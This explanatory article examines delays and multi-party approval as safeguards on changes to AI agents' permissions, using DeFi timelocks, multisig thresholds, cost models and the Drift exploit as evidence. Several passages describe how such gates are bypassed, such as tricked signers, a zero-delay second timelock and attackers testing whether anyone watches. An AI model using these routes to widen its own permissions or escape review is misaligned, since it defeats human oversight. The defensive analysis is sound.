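# Delay and multi-party approval as safeguards for changing an AI agent's permissions

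## What it means to delay or jointly approve a permission change

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses software tools to edit files, run commands and call other services without a person typing each step. An agent's permissions are its rights to use a tool, a credential, data or money, and software outside the agent enforces them. Organizations change these permissions as they give agents more work, and two safeguards can keep a bad change from doing harm. A delay makes the change wait for a fixed time before it takes effect, so that somebody can still stop it. Multi-party approval requires several people to consent to the change. Both safeguards are older than AI agents. Decentralized finance, which consists of financial services that run as public programs on blockchains, has used them for years to control who may alter those programs.

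Suppose a coding agent may edit the files of one project. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works much like this in its "accept edits" mode, where it creates and changes files in its working directory without asking. The agent fixes a bug and then asks for permission to deploy to production, which means putting its code on the servers that customers use. If the team keeps its code on GitHub, it can list up to six people or groups as reviewers, one of whom must approve each deployment, and can add a timer of up to 30 days, according to GitHub's *Deployments and environments* guide. Until a reviewer approves, the deployment job cannot read the passwords and keys the team has stored for production.

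A yes from the developer could now mean that this one deployment may go ahead, or that the agent may deploy from now on without asking. The developer might also change the gate itself, by removing the timer or adding another reviewer.

### Approving an action, expanding a permission, changing the rules

Software tends to offer these decisions in the same menu. Anthropic's documentation shows the prompt that Claude Code displays in manual mode before it runs a project's tests. The prompt has four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of that form; yes, and switch to auto mode; no. A plain yes runs the command once. "Don't ask again" saves a rule that applies in every later session in that repository, so it is a standing approval. In auto mode, a second model checks the agent's actions in place of the developer.

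Researchers draw similar distinctions using different terms. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes approvals that permit one sensitive operation from those that expand the agent's grant, which is the share of the user's authority that the agent has received for a task. *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (2026) separates permission, which is what an agent may reach, from privilege, which is the power to approve, grant or revoke. In the broad sense, a permission change is any change to what an agent may do, or to who may change that and how. It can be an expansion, which adds rights, or a reduction, which removes them.

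Permission changes and single actions need different safeguards because a reviewer can't see everything a lasting permission will allow. Someone who approves one deployment can read the code that is about to go out. *ZeroGate* (2026), a design for approving agents' requests, takes advantage of this by limiting each approval to one exact action. The approval works once and soon expires, and a different file or destination needs a new one, so a reviewer's mistake can do only as much damage as that one action. Someone who lets the agent deploy from now on is approving code that hasn't been written yet. The permission may also allow more than the reviewer realizes. In Claude Code, a developer who wants to start programs inside a development environment might save a rule that allows "devbox run" followed by anything, but that rule also allows a command that deletes the project's files.

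A change to the rules can do even more harm, because it can disable the check that would have caught the next mistake. An attacker who hijacks the agent and gets the reviewer list cut to one careless person no longer has to justify each deployment. GitHub lets administrators bypass its deployment gates by default, so under that setting, making someone an administrator also lets them skip the gates. Some vendors let organizations take such decisions away from individual users. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* guide for Codex, its coding agent, describes requirements that administrators set and users cannot override, including the approval policy and who reviews approvals.

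Severity also matters. Wiping a production database is a single action, but it is far worse than a lasting permission to run tests. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that tasks with irreversible effects call for stricter limits on authority than tasks whose effects someone can undo. The ranking therefore holds between decisions about the same right. For example, a lasting permission to deploy deserves a stronger gate than one deployment.

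Longer delays and extra approvals also suit permission expansions and rule changes better because these are less frequent than individual actions. An agent may want approval for dozens of actions in a day, and people who face too many prompts often grant too much, according to Michael and Roesner's survey of permission systems, *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). A team might expand the agent's permissions once a month and change the list of reviewers even less often, so requiring two more signatures or a day's wait for these changes adds little burden.

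### Who controls a program that holds money

Decentralized finance faces the same problem with smart contracts. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in common and that anyone can read. People run the program by sending it transactions. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (Dotan, Yaish and colleagues, 2023) describes exchanges and lending services that are built from smart contracts and hold billions of dollars of users' money.

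Most of these services have some settings that can be changed. A lending service has to list new assets, adjust interest rates and perhaps pause in an emergency, and the account that can do this is its administrator. The account proves its identity by signing transactions with a private key, which is a secret number. *Rectifying Administrated ERC20 Tokens* (2021) warns that whoever steals the administrator's key becomes the administrator. Stolen or leaked keys accounted for 43.8% of the cryptocurrency that hackers took in 2024, according to figures from the analytics firm Chainalysis that the security company Trail of Bits cites in *Maturing your smart contracts beyond private key risk* (2025).

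The most powerful setting is the code. A smart contract's code normally can't be changed, even to fix bugs, so developers often split the program in two, as *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (2024) describes. Users interact with a proxy contract whose address never changes. The proxy passes their requests to an implementation contract, which holds the working code, and the administrator can point the proxy at a new implementation. A program built this way is called an upgradeable contract. Whoever controls the pointer can make the program do anything, including send everyone's deposits to a stranger.

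A single account, a group whose members must sign together, or a vote can control the pointer. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (2025) lists all three among the ways projects govern upgrades. Voters usually use governance tokens, each of which carries one vote. An organization whose members vote this way on changes to its software and funds is called a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO. Token holders who don't have time to follow every proposal can lend their votes to a delegate. Because the tokens trade on open markets, someone who has never used the program can buy votes on changes to it.

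### The life of a queued change

Until 2019, the administrators of Compound, a lending service, could change its contracts at once. OpenZeppelin (2019), a company that writes and audits smart-contract code, then reviewed a patch that put the administrators' powers behind a timelock, software that holds an approved change for a fixed minimum time before it takes effect. After that, every change had to wait in a public queue for at least two days, which gave users who disliked it time to withdraw their money. OpenZeppelin described this as a move from "instant, forced" upgrades to delayed ones that users could opt out of.

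A later version of Compound's rules put a token vote in front of the queue, so a change passes through five steps.

1. **Propose.** In the version that Compound calls Governor Bravo, any address with more than 25,000 of its COMP tokens may propose a change.
2. **Approve.** Token holders and delegates vote for three days, with the voting weight they had when the proposal started. The change needs a majority and a quorum, the minimum voting power that must take part or vote in favor for a decision to count. Here the quorum is 400,000 votes in favor.
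3. **Queue.** The approved change enters the timelock. In OpenZeppelin's *Timelock Controller*, a ready-made timelock, the account that does this has the proposer role, which can cause confusion, since the approval has to come earlier. Projects get it by giving the proposer role to a voting contract or to a group account. The timelock labels the change with a code computed from its exact contents, so nobody can swap in different contents later without starting again.
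4. **Wait.** The change sits in public view until the minimum delay runs out. In Compound's case that takes two days.
5. **Execute or cancel.** After the wait, an account with the executor role can put the change into effect; a project may also open this role to anyone. At any time before execution, a canceller, a person or body able to stop a queued change but not to make one, can strike it out. The proposer may queue it again, but the clock then starts from zero.

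The canceller is often a small group. Dotan and colleagues found that on Aave, another lending service, six of the ten guardians had to sign to cancel a proposal. By default, OpenZeppelin's software also gives the canceller role to the initial proposers. This lets a proposer cancel their own mistake, but it doesn't protect against a thief who has taken over the only proposer account. A project that wants that protection needs a canceller with a separate account.

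The GitHub gate from the opening example has similar parts in a different order. Its timer starts when someone triggers the deployment, and a reviewer's approval can come after the timer has run out. The deployment then proceeds at once, leaving colleagues no time to object. A timelock starts its clock after approval, which guarantees time for objections.

Someone also has to decide who may start the process. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a production system whose designers bar AI agents from opening a multi-party approval request, however well the agents have behaved. That is stricter than the coding example, in which the agent requests the change and people decide whether to approve it.

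#### Why the delay must apply to itself

If a timelock's administrator could change the delay on the spot, a thief with the administrator's key could set it to zero and then do whatever he liked. OpenZeppelin's timelock prevents this by allowing a change to the minimum delay only through the queue, under the delay in force at the time. Adding a proposer or removing a canceller also has to wait, because the timelock is its own administrator. A project can appoint an outside administrator to ease the initial setup, but that account can hand out roles without waiting, so OpenZeppelin advises that it give up its powers promptly. The voting system in *An Architecture for Decentralised Deployment and Operation of Blockchain Applications* (2026) similarly requires anyone who wants a shorter delay or voting period to win a vote under the current ones.

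Applying a delay to changes in the delay itself makes mistakes hard to correct. OpenZeppelin's auditors noticed that one malformed transaction could set Compound's delay to an enormous value, and any correction would then have had to wait out that delay. Compound responded by capping the delay at 30 days.

A canceller who can stop any change can also stop their own removal. The 2019 audit found a similar problem with Compound's pause guardian, an account that could freeze certain functions immediately. A malicious guardian could have blocked its own replacement, and Compound changed the procedure so that only the administrator could choose a guardian. Maple Finance's *GovernorTimelock*, the timelock of a lending service, lets the canceller block ordinary proposals but not role changes, probably for the same reason. This means the canceller also cannot stop a thief who queues a role change.

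OpenZeppelin's *Timelock API Reference* warns of another way around a delay. If a program doesn't check which timelock a change came from, someone who holds the right roles can create a second timelock with a delay of zero and send the change through that.

#### Why someone has to watch

A timelock delays a malicious change but still executes it, just as it would a good one. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a delay is most useful when people can detect the problem and some authorized party can still cancel, veto or pause. Trail of Bits calls a timelock that nobody monitors worthless.

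The protection a delay gives depends on the response window, the time between a change becoming visible and taking effect. Defenders have to detect, diagnose and cancel a bad change within that window. Suppose an alert reaches the security team ten hours after a bad change enters the queue, the team needs six hours to work out what the change does, and the cancellers need twelve hours to collect their signatures. The response takes 28 hours, which fits within a 48-hour delay with 20 hours to spare but exceeds a 24-hour delay by four. The window can be longer than the delay if the change is public before it enters the queue. A change that goes through Compound's vote is public for at least five days, three of voting and two in the queue, whereas a small group that gathers its signatures in private gives outsiders only the time in the queue.

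Users of a financial service can also withdraw their deposits during the delay, even if nobody cancels the change. For Compound, this was the main purpose of the delay. A company whose agent is about to gain access to its production servers has no comparable exit, so it relies more on whoever can cancel the change.

In an emergency, a delay makes honest administrators wait too. Compound's remedy was a pause guardian, which could stop new loans immediately but could not stop users from withdrawing or repaying. After the audit, the guardian also lost the power to lift its own pauses, so permissions could be reduced at once but restoring them had to wait.

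### How a multisig counts approvals

A multisig is an account that carries out an action only when a set number of its listed keyholders have signed it. That number is the threshold, the k in the notation k-of-n. In the 2-of-3 example in OpenZeppelin's *Multisig Account* guide, any two of the three keyholders can act together. A thief with only one key can't use the account, and if one key is lost, the holders of the other two still can.

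Safe, a widely used multisig, stores a list of owners and a signature threshold on the blockchain. Someone drafts a transaction, such as an instruction to upgrade a contract. Each owner who agrees signs a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail changes. Someone then submits the transaction with the signatures. The account recomputes the hash and checks that each signer is a current owner, that each signature is valid, and that there are enough signatures to meet the threshold. It also requires the signatures in a fixed order, which makes it easy to reject two from the same owner. The transaction goes through only if every check succeeds.

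These checks can establish that the owners signed, but not that they understood what they were signing. In April 2026, thieves took $285 million from the exchange Drift after tricking two keyholders into approving malicious transactions in advance, according to QuillAudits' *The Admin Audit Checklist* (2026).

Adding or removing a multisig owner, or changing the approval threshold, takes a transaction that meets the current threshold, just as an ordinary payment does. Safe's *addOwnerWithThreshold* function adds an owner and sets a new threshold in a single step. The threshold requirement stops outsiders from adding themselves, but it also lets any three owners of a 3-of-5 multisig remove the other two or lower the threshold to one.

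Safe also lets owners enable modules, which are separate contracts that can act for the account without any owner's signature. Modules can be useful for routine payments, but anyone who persuades three owners to enable a harmful one needs no further signatures from them.

One answer is to control the rules separately. For exchanges that store large reserves, Trail of Bits' *Safer cold storage on Ethereum* (2025) recommends two multisigs with strictly separate powers, one of them for configuration. Another answer is to monitor the membership. *Lessons Not Learned* (2026) proposes a checklist for bridges, the services that move assets between blockchains. Its checks include any unexplained change of signers, or any lowered threshold, in the previous 90 days.

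A multisig has a fixed list of approvers with one signature each, whereas in a token vote, participants' votes are weighted by their tokens, so a quorum of 400,000 votes could come from a thousand people or from one. Madhwal and colleagues note that a single delegate may be able to meet even a high quorum.

On its own, a multisig acts as soon as the last required signature arrives, which leaves no time for second thoughts. Trail of Bits therefore recommends placing timelocks behind multisigs and dividing the administrator's powers among at least four roles:

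| Role | Threshold | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrading the code | High | Long |
| Everyday settings | Medium | Medium |
| Pausing in an emergency | Fairly low | None |
| Cancelling queued changes | Low, or a single key | None |

The delay and approval requirements are stricter for more powerful permissions and looser where speed protects users. Upgrades are rare, so a slow procedure for them disrupts little. The same company warns that every extra role and timelock can be misconfigured. Its scheme is expert advice from a firm that sells design reviews, and whether protocols that use it lose less money would have to be measured separately.

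### Decentralized finance as evidence

Companies seldom publish how they change their agents' permissions, and outsiders tend to hear that an internal gate has failed only if the company tells them. By contrast, anyone can look up on a blockchain how many parties it takes to upgrade a contract, how long an upgrade must wait, and whether some account can skip the wait. The checklist in *Lessons Not Learned* relies on such lookups. Madhwal and colleagues similarly call DAOs "unusually observable" because outsiders can often reconstruct the histories of proposals and votes, the voting power of delegates, and the rules themselves.

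Smart contracts also face real attackers. A company's internal security exercise tests a gate against colleagues with a few weeks and a budget, whereas a smart contract holding a hundred million dollars is exposed to anyone in the world who can read code or write a convincing message, for as long as the money stays there. When the gate fails, the ledger records how much money was taken and when. Companies that grant permissions to AI agents have nothing comparable yet. The comparison holds better for human approvers than for AI ones. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that two AI agents, one acting and one reviewing, give weaker assurance than two people would.

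The main bias in this evidence is that failures get reported more fully than attacks that never happened. A theft produces a dollar figure, a technical post-mortem and a week of news. A thief who reads a contract, finds a seven-day delay and an alert security team, and moves on to an easier target leaves no trace. Cancelled changes stay on the ledger, but without a loss there is little reason for anyone to write about them. Madhwal and colleagues therefore use incidents to show how mechanisms behave under pressure and decline to infer from them how often governance fails. A list of robbed protocols that had timelocks can show how thieves got past a delay, but not what share of thieves the delay turned away, so incident reports read alone will make both safeguards look weaker than they are.

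## What theory predicts about thresholds and delay length

Probability can fill part of the gap that incident records leave. Two small models, one for approvals and one for waiting, show which quantities matter most. Both are illustrations that use round numbers rather than measurements, and attackers can exploit some of their assumptions.

### How many approvals to require

A threshold can fail in two ways. An attacker may collect enough approvals to pass a bad change, or honest approvers may be unable to collect enough to pass a good one. The same formula covers both. Suppose an attacker has a probability p of compromising any one approver, by stealing a key or deceiving its holder, and the fall of one approver makes no other's more likely. The probability that at least k of n approvers fall is then

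P(k or more) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i people out of n. If p is 5%, a 2-of-5 multisig fails about 2.3% of the time and a 3-of-5 about 0.12%. One more required signature cuts the risk almost twentyfold.

A higher threshold lowers availability. If each approver has an 80% chance of answering within an hour, a 2-of-5 multisig gets enough signatures in that hour 99% of the time, a 3-of-5 94% and a 4-of-5 only 74%. A team that required four signatures would see about a quarter of its urgent changes stall for more than an hour.

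Adding signers without raising the threshold makes theft easier, since the attacker has more people to try. A 3-of-7 multisig fails 0.38% of the time, three times as often as a 3-of-5. Raising both the number of signers and the threshold works better. A 4-of-7 fails 0.02% of the time and gets its signatures within the hour 97% of the time, and both figures are better than the 3-of-5's.

Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, combine the two kinds of failure into one expected loss. Their bitcoin owner loses everything, V, if too few signatures are within reach, and has an even chance of losing everything if the owner and an attacker can both meet the threshold. With U for the owner's chance of meeting it and A for the attacker's, the expected loss is V·(1 − U) + ½·V·U·A. Both chances fall as the threshold τ = k/n rises. Ray and Saraswathi set U = 1 − aτ²/2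 and A = 1 − bτ²/2, which gives a best threshold of

τ = √((b − a) / (ab)).

Here b measures how quickly a higher threshold shuts out the attacker, and a measures how quickly it shuts out the owner. Surprisingly, an owner who raises b by moving the keys into a safe should then require more signatures rather than fewer, because each extra signature now obstructs the attacker more than before.

The formula is more useful for showing which way to adjust a setting than for choosing its value. In the paper's example, with a = 1 and b = 2.5, the best threshold is about 0.77, close to 4-of-5, but it locks the owner out 30% of the time. The model also treats 2-of-3 and 4-of-6 as equivalent because the fractions match, whereas under the binomial formula, with p at 5%, a 2-of-3 fails 0.73% of the time and a 4-of-6 less than 0.01%. A lockout also usually does less harm for a permission change than in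 the bitcoin case, because the change can wait until an approver is available, unless the keys are permanently lost.

Ray and Saraswathi consider addressing that danger with thresholds that fall over time, such as a company's 2-of-3 threshold that becomes 1-of-3 after a year. They find that a falling threshold suits keys that become harder for both the owner and the attacker to reach. If the attacker's access grows faster than the owner's decays, the threshold should rise instead.

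### When one deception fools everyone

All these figures assume that approvers fail independently. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that a single deception fools all five. Thieves have, for example, tampered with screens to show each approver a harmless transaction. The 3-of-5 multisig then fails with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012, or about 1.1%, almost ten times as often as before.

| Threshold | Fails, approvers independent | Fails, with a 1% shared deception | Enough answers within the hour |
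|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 99% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 1.1% | 94% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 1.0% | 74% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 1.0% | 33% |

Raising the threshold alone cannot bring the risk below 1%. Requiring four signatures instead of three removes a tenth of the remaining risk but makes urgent changes far slower. Halving the chance of a shared deception, perhaps by having approvers check the transaction on different devices with different software, lowers the 3-of-5 risk to 0.6% and slows changes much less. Past a modest threshold, making approvers more independent reduces risk more than adding signatures does.

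Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, a single fault or deception that defeats several approvers together. They usually quantify it with Fleming's beta factor, the share of a component's failures that take down the whole group at once. In the example above, beta is about 17%. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes the beta factor as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related control systems. The real value of beta is hard to find. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that engineers generally have a lot of information about how often single components fail but very little about how often they fail together. The figures in the table's third column consist mostly of the 1%, which is a guess.

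Even partial correlation between approvers' errors weakens multi-party approval. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives the example of two checks that each fail 5% of the time. If they were independent, both would fail 0.25% of the time. With the correlation measured between two steps of an AI security agent, both would fail 1.67% of the time, or 6.7 times as often.

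Adding people can also make each of them less careful. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards at nuclear facilities could increase the danger they were hired to reduce. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, names the three mechanisms behind Sagan's warning: common-mode error, social shirking (each guard leaves the work to the others) and overcompensation (an organization that feels safer takes more risks). His simulation of a generic security system supported two of these, including common-mode error. Even a little shirking can outweigh the benefit of a larger group. By the binomial formula, if a team goes from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 approval and each member's chance of being fooled doubles from 5% to 10%, the chance of failure rises from 0.73% to 0.86%.

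Many of these programs run on the Ethereum blockchain. Its founder, Buterin (2025), uses the same arithmetic in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* to ask how much power a security council, a small group with emergency powers, should keep. He considers councils that can overrule a proof system, the software that checks whether a network built on top of Ethereum has reported its results correctly. He gives each member an independent 10% chance of being "broken", which means both signing wrong things and failing to sign right ones. A 4-of-7 council with full control fails 0.27% of the time. A 6-of-8 council forces through a wrong answer only 0.002% of the time, but it has a 3.8% chance of containing three or more broken members, which would leave it unable to correct a faulty proof system.

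By Buterin's numbers, the 6-of-8 council is the better choice if the proof system has less than about a 7% chance of failing, and abolishing the override is better only once that chance falls to about 0.002%. He adds that members could collude or be compromised by the same hack or coercion. He describes putting at least three of the eight members outside the main organization, so that insiders hold at most five of the six votes needed, but he considers this mitigation far from perfect.

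### How long a change should wait

A delay gives defenders time to catch a harmful change, and it holds up every honest one. Let q be the chance that a change is harmful, H the harm it would do, m the mean time in hours that defenders need to detect and stop it, c the hourly cost of keeping an honest change waiting, and d the delay. The expected cost of a change is

q·H·exp(−d/m) + (1 − q)·c·d.

The term exp(−d/m) is the chance that nobody has stopped a harmful change after d hours, if defenders are as likely to catch it in one hour as in the next. One more hour of delay reduces the expected harm by (q·H/m)·exp(−d/m) and adds (1 − q)·c in waiting. The delay is worth extending until the two are equal, which happens at

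d = m · ln( q·H / ((1 − q)·c·m) ).

If the logarithm is negative, even the first hour costs more than it saves and the best delay is zero.

If a change has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, $100 million is at risk, defenders need 12 hours on average to stop a harmful change, and waiting costs $1,000 an hour, the best delay is about 25 hours, which still lets 12% of harmful changes through. The expected cost per change is then $37,000, compared with $100,000 with no delay, $50,000 with a two-day delay like Compound's, and $168,000 with a week's delay. A long enough delay can therefore cost more than no delay.

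The best delay grows only with the logarithm of the harm, so ten times the harm adds 28 hours. Faster detection has a much larger effect. Cutting detection time from 12 hours to one lowers the best delay to under five hours and the expected cost to $5,600, so a team with money to spend on this gate should probably put it into monitoring. As detection slows, the best delay rises to a maximum of about 37 hours and then falls. It reaches zero when detection takes about 100 hours, because a delay would then hold up honest changes while defenders would still usually respond too late.

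If waiting costs $20,000 an hour, as when the change is a repair and customers can't use the service until it goes in, the best delay is zero. In this example, that is true for any waiting cost above about $8,300 an hour, and this is the argument for a separate emergency route. But the urgent change still has an expected harm of $100,000, so the emergency route needs some other protection, such as more signatures or tighter limits on what it can do.

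System administrators have faced the same choice for decades. In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) weighed the risk of installing a faulty security patch, which falls as other people try it, against the risk of a break-in, which rises with delay. They recommended patching when the two expected costs are equal, and treated patching at once as an extreme case for sites with a very high risk of penetration and plenty of resources for testing. The point where the costs are equal isn't quite where their total is lowest, but it can be close. In the example above, it comes at 20 hours instead of the optimal 25, which makes the total expected cost about 5% higher. Because the chance of a break-in is hard to estimate, Beattie and colleagues advised patching after either ten or thirty days in practice. LWN's *When should one apply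 security patches?* (2002) pointed out that the calculation changes if attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

Software teams now use similar delays against malicious updates. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating the outside code a project relies on, can wait for a set "cooldown" before proposing a new release. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, found that 64.3% of the general delays set by early adopters were seven days. This suggests that people accept a round default rather than weigh the trade-offs for their own project, much as multisig owners settle on 2-of-3.

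The comparison with permission changes is limited because other people install a new release during its cooldown and may run into the problem. Nobody uses a permission change while it waits in a queue, so defenders have to find the danger by reading the proposed change.

### Where the delay model fails

In the model, a defender might stop a bad change in its first minute, but real teams always need some time. Suppose the team in the earlier example always needs its 18 hours to diagnose and cancel a change after an alert, and the alert takes 12 hours on average. Any delay under 18 hours is then useless, and the best delay becomes 18 plus 25, or about 43 hours.

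Some harmful changes would never raise an alert. If defenders would miss half of all harmful changes however long they waited, the best delay falls to 17 hours and the expected cost more than doubles, to $79,000. If they would miss more than 88%, the best delay is zero. It is also zero when nobody can cancel the change, unless users can leave during the wait. These figures roughly quantify Madhwal and colleagues' condition that somebody must be able both to notice the problem and to stop it.

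A patient attacker undermines the model's predictions most, because he loses almost nothing by waiting and can choose when to act. If detection takes an average of 48 hours over a holiday weekend instead of 12, a bad change that enters the queue on Friday has a 59% chance of going undetected through a 25-hour delay. Teams should therefore base the delay on detection times over their slowest weekend rather than on an average day.

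An attacker can also check whether anybody is watching before making a harmful request. *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who posted more than 20 spam proposals to one DAO over two months, saw that nobody else voted on any of them, and only then submitted the one that took the money. Or the attacker can spend the time earning trust, as the person behind the 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, a file-compression tool, did with its maintainer. No delay that a team could tolerate will stop a permission that looks reasonable while it is pending and does harm a month later.

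The model also errs in the other direction because it holds q fixed. A long delay with a good canceller may lead attackers to go elsewhere, so that fewer harmful changes enter the queue.

### What an emergency power costs

Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, offer a formula for choosing who should hold the power to freeze or pause a program during an attack. For any arrangement of emergency powers,

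expected cost = centralization cost + Σ Pr(h) · (containment time · damage rate of h + blast cost),

where the sum runs over the types of incident h that might occur.

The centralization cost arises because users trust a program less when somebody has the power to freeze it, even if nobody ever uses that power. Pr(h) is the probability of an incident of type h. Containment time is how long the holders of the power take to stop the attack, and the damage rate is the loss per unit of time until they do. The blast cost is the disruption to uninvolved users when the holders use the power. Elem and Talmon count it once, however long the pause lasts, arguing that a three-hour pause does not do three times the damage of a one-hour pause. This assumption is less plausible for a pause of a week than for one of an hour.

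Suppose, for example, that there is a 2% chance each year of an attack that takes $1 million an hour, and that a pause disrupts $100,000 worth of business. Leaving aside what centralization costs users, the expected cost is $12,000 a year with a few keyholders who can act in half an hour and $32,000 with a council that takes 90 minutes. (Both times are close to the medians that Elem and Talmon measured.) With a token vote that takes three days, it is $1.4 million, assuming the program holds at least the $72 million an attacker could take in that time. The vote is therefore too slow, but the council is a better choice than the keyholders if its centralization cost is lower by more than $20,000 a year.

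The centralization cost is very hard to estimate. Elem and Talmon calculate it as the project's market value, times a discount for the arrangement, times one minus a score from −1 to 1 for how favorably the community views intervention. For a project worth $100 million with a neutral community, changing the discount by just 0.02 percentage points changes the cost by $20,000. They describe such terms as "structured thinking tools" rather than quantities a designer can estimate with confidence, and the forum post that introduced the framework, *Legitimate Overrides*, lists the size of this cost as an open question.

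The score also measures community sentiment and omits the risk of attack, so a perfectly enthusiastic community brings the centralization cost to zero even if the emergency keys are easy to steal. The threshold model can estimate that risk. With the 1% chance of a shared deception, a determined attack has a 3.2% chance of compromising a 2-of-5 emergency group. That low threshold is acceptable if the group can only pause the program, because the expected loss is 3.2% of $100,000, or $3,200. If the group can also replace the code of a program that holds $100 million, the expected loss is $3.2 million.

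Six of eight council members may not be able to sign fast enough in a crisis, so Buterin proposes a threshold of one for delaying withdrawals. Any single member could delay them by one or two weeks while the others gather. He assumes each member has a 10% chance of being broken, which gives a 57% chance that at least one of the eight is. A network that adopts this should therefore expect some needless delays and make sure that one member can't keep renewing them.

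### When buying a majority pays

The binomial formula doesn't fit a token vote, because an attacker can buy more votes. According to Feichtinger and colleagues, this is profitable only if the DAO's treasury, excluding its own governance tokens, is worth more than the capital needed to buy enough votes. They exclude those tokens because the price would probably collapse after an attack.

The number of votes needed to pass a proposal depends on the rules. Many DAOs count only tokens delegated before voting starts. Suppose holders have delegated 10 million tokens at $2 each. An outsider who buys undelegated tokens and delegates them to himself needs slightly more than 10 million to be sure of winning, which costs over $20 million. Insiders who have already delegated their tokens need only about half of the existing votes, worth about $10 million. A $15 million treasury could therefore tempt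 a coalition of insiders to vote it to themselves, even though it is too small to attract the outsider. Feichtinger and colleagues knew of no case in which insiders had done so.

The condition probably makes DAOs look safer than they are. The outsider can sell his tokens after the attack, so his real cost is the fall in their price plus trading fees. If the price drops by 60%, he loses $12 million on his $20 million purchase but still profits from taking the $15 million treasury. He needs fewer tokens if many delegates don't vote, and he may not need any if he can bribe delegates. Delegates often vote with far more tokens than they own, so they lose little when the price falls. But buying that many tokens pushes the price up, and there may not be enough for sale.

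A timelock adds to the risk for an attacker who buys votes, but often not by much. Feichtinger and colleagues note that a longer timelock forces the attacker to keep at least enough votes to make a proposal until the change takes effect. Under Compound's rules that is about 25,000 tokens, while the quorum is 400,000. Since those rules fix voting weights when the proposal starts, the attacker could sell nearly all the rest before the timelock even began. A longer delay would then hardly change the cost of the attack, and its value would be the extra time it gave someone to cancel the change.

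## Incident reports: approvals obtained by deception or stolen keys

On April 1, 2026, thieves took over Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, using approvals that its keyholders had signed in advance. The keyholders still had their keys, and the exchange's code worked as designed. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026) finds that attacks on people, such as tricking signers or stealing their keys, caused between 65.6% and 74.6% of losses in each year from 2023 to 2025. A few very large thefts dominate those totals, including one from the exchange Bybit that makes up 18.4% of all losses in the study's four years.

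### How two signatures took over Drift

A five-member security council held the Drift exchange's most powerful rights. It could list new assets, choose price sources, raise withdrawal limits and appoint a new administrator. Any two members could make these changes immediately, according to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026). Blockaid's *$285M Gone* describes the council as a way to act quickly in an emergency without a full vote, but its powers went far beyond pausing the exchange.

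The thieves prepared for about six months. *Inside the Drift Exploit* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that people posing as a trading firm met Drift contributors at conferences in the fall of 2025, deposited more than $1 million of their own money, and kept meeting contributors in person until March. One contributor opened a code repository the group had shared, and another installed its wallet app. Choudhury thinks these actions gave the thieves the access or information they needed to mislead the signers. Drift later announced that the security firm Mandiant had attributed the theft to a North Korean group.

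The thieves collected the approvals twice. By March 23, two council members had signed transactions that would help make an address controlled by the thieves the new administrator. On March 27, Drift replaced the council because one member was changing, which voided the signatures. By March 30, the thieves had two signatures valid for the new council. BlockSec suggests that the replacement may have helped them, since signers expect unusual administrative requests during a handover. Drift called the method "transaction misrepresentation", which Four Pillars, a research firm, takes to mean that the signers believed they were approving a routine operation.

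On April 1 Drift made a small test withdrawal. About a minute later, at roughly 16:05 UTC, the thieves submitted both transactions. The first proposed the new administrator and recorded one approval. The second added the other approval and carried out the change, giving the thieves control of the exchange in about two seconds.

The thieves then used their new administrator powers to make the exchange accept a token they had invented as collateral, value it with a price feed they controlled, and raise the withdrawal limits on five major assets. They borrowed against the worthless token and took the real assets in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes. According to Four Pillars, Drift first warned the public at about 18:10. Drift paused the program at 18:31, almost two and a half hours after the takeover.

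Withdrawal limits are meant to slow this kind of theft, but at Drift they gave no protection against a bad administrator, because the administrator could raise them. Four Pillars argues that the program should have capped how much a newly listed asset could count as collateral, or imposed a separate delay on changes to that setting.

BlockSec puts the loss at $285.3 million and Drift at $295.4 million, probably because they counted different things. BlockSec added up what reached the thieves' withdrawal account. Drift measured its users' balances when it paused the program, partly to include money that people unconnected with the thieves had borrowed and withdrawn during the attack.

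### Whether Drift had removed a delay

The council had no delay on April 1, but accounts differ on whether it had one before March 27. TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist* states that replacing the council eliminated a delay. Choudhury agrees and describes the earlier delay as "typically 24 to 72 hours". Neither gives the old council's setting, and "typically" seems to describe common industry practice more than Drift itself. BlockSec reports only that the delay was zero at the time of the attack. Accounts also conflict on the signature threshold. OneKey's *Drift Exploit Raises Red Flags* (2026) relays a report that the replacement changed the threshold to 2-of-5, but in BlockSec's timeline two signatures were already enough on March 23.

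The claim that Drift removed a delay is therefore unproven. The first set of signatures is weak evidence against it, since the thieves had prepared a takeover under the old council, and a delay of a day or more would have given Drift time to notice. But the thieves may have gambled that nobody would look. The old council's settings are public on the blockchain, so checking them could settle the question.

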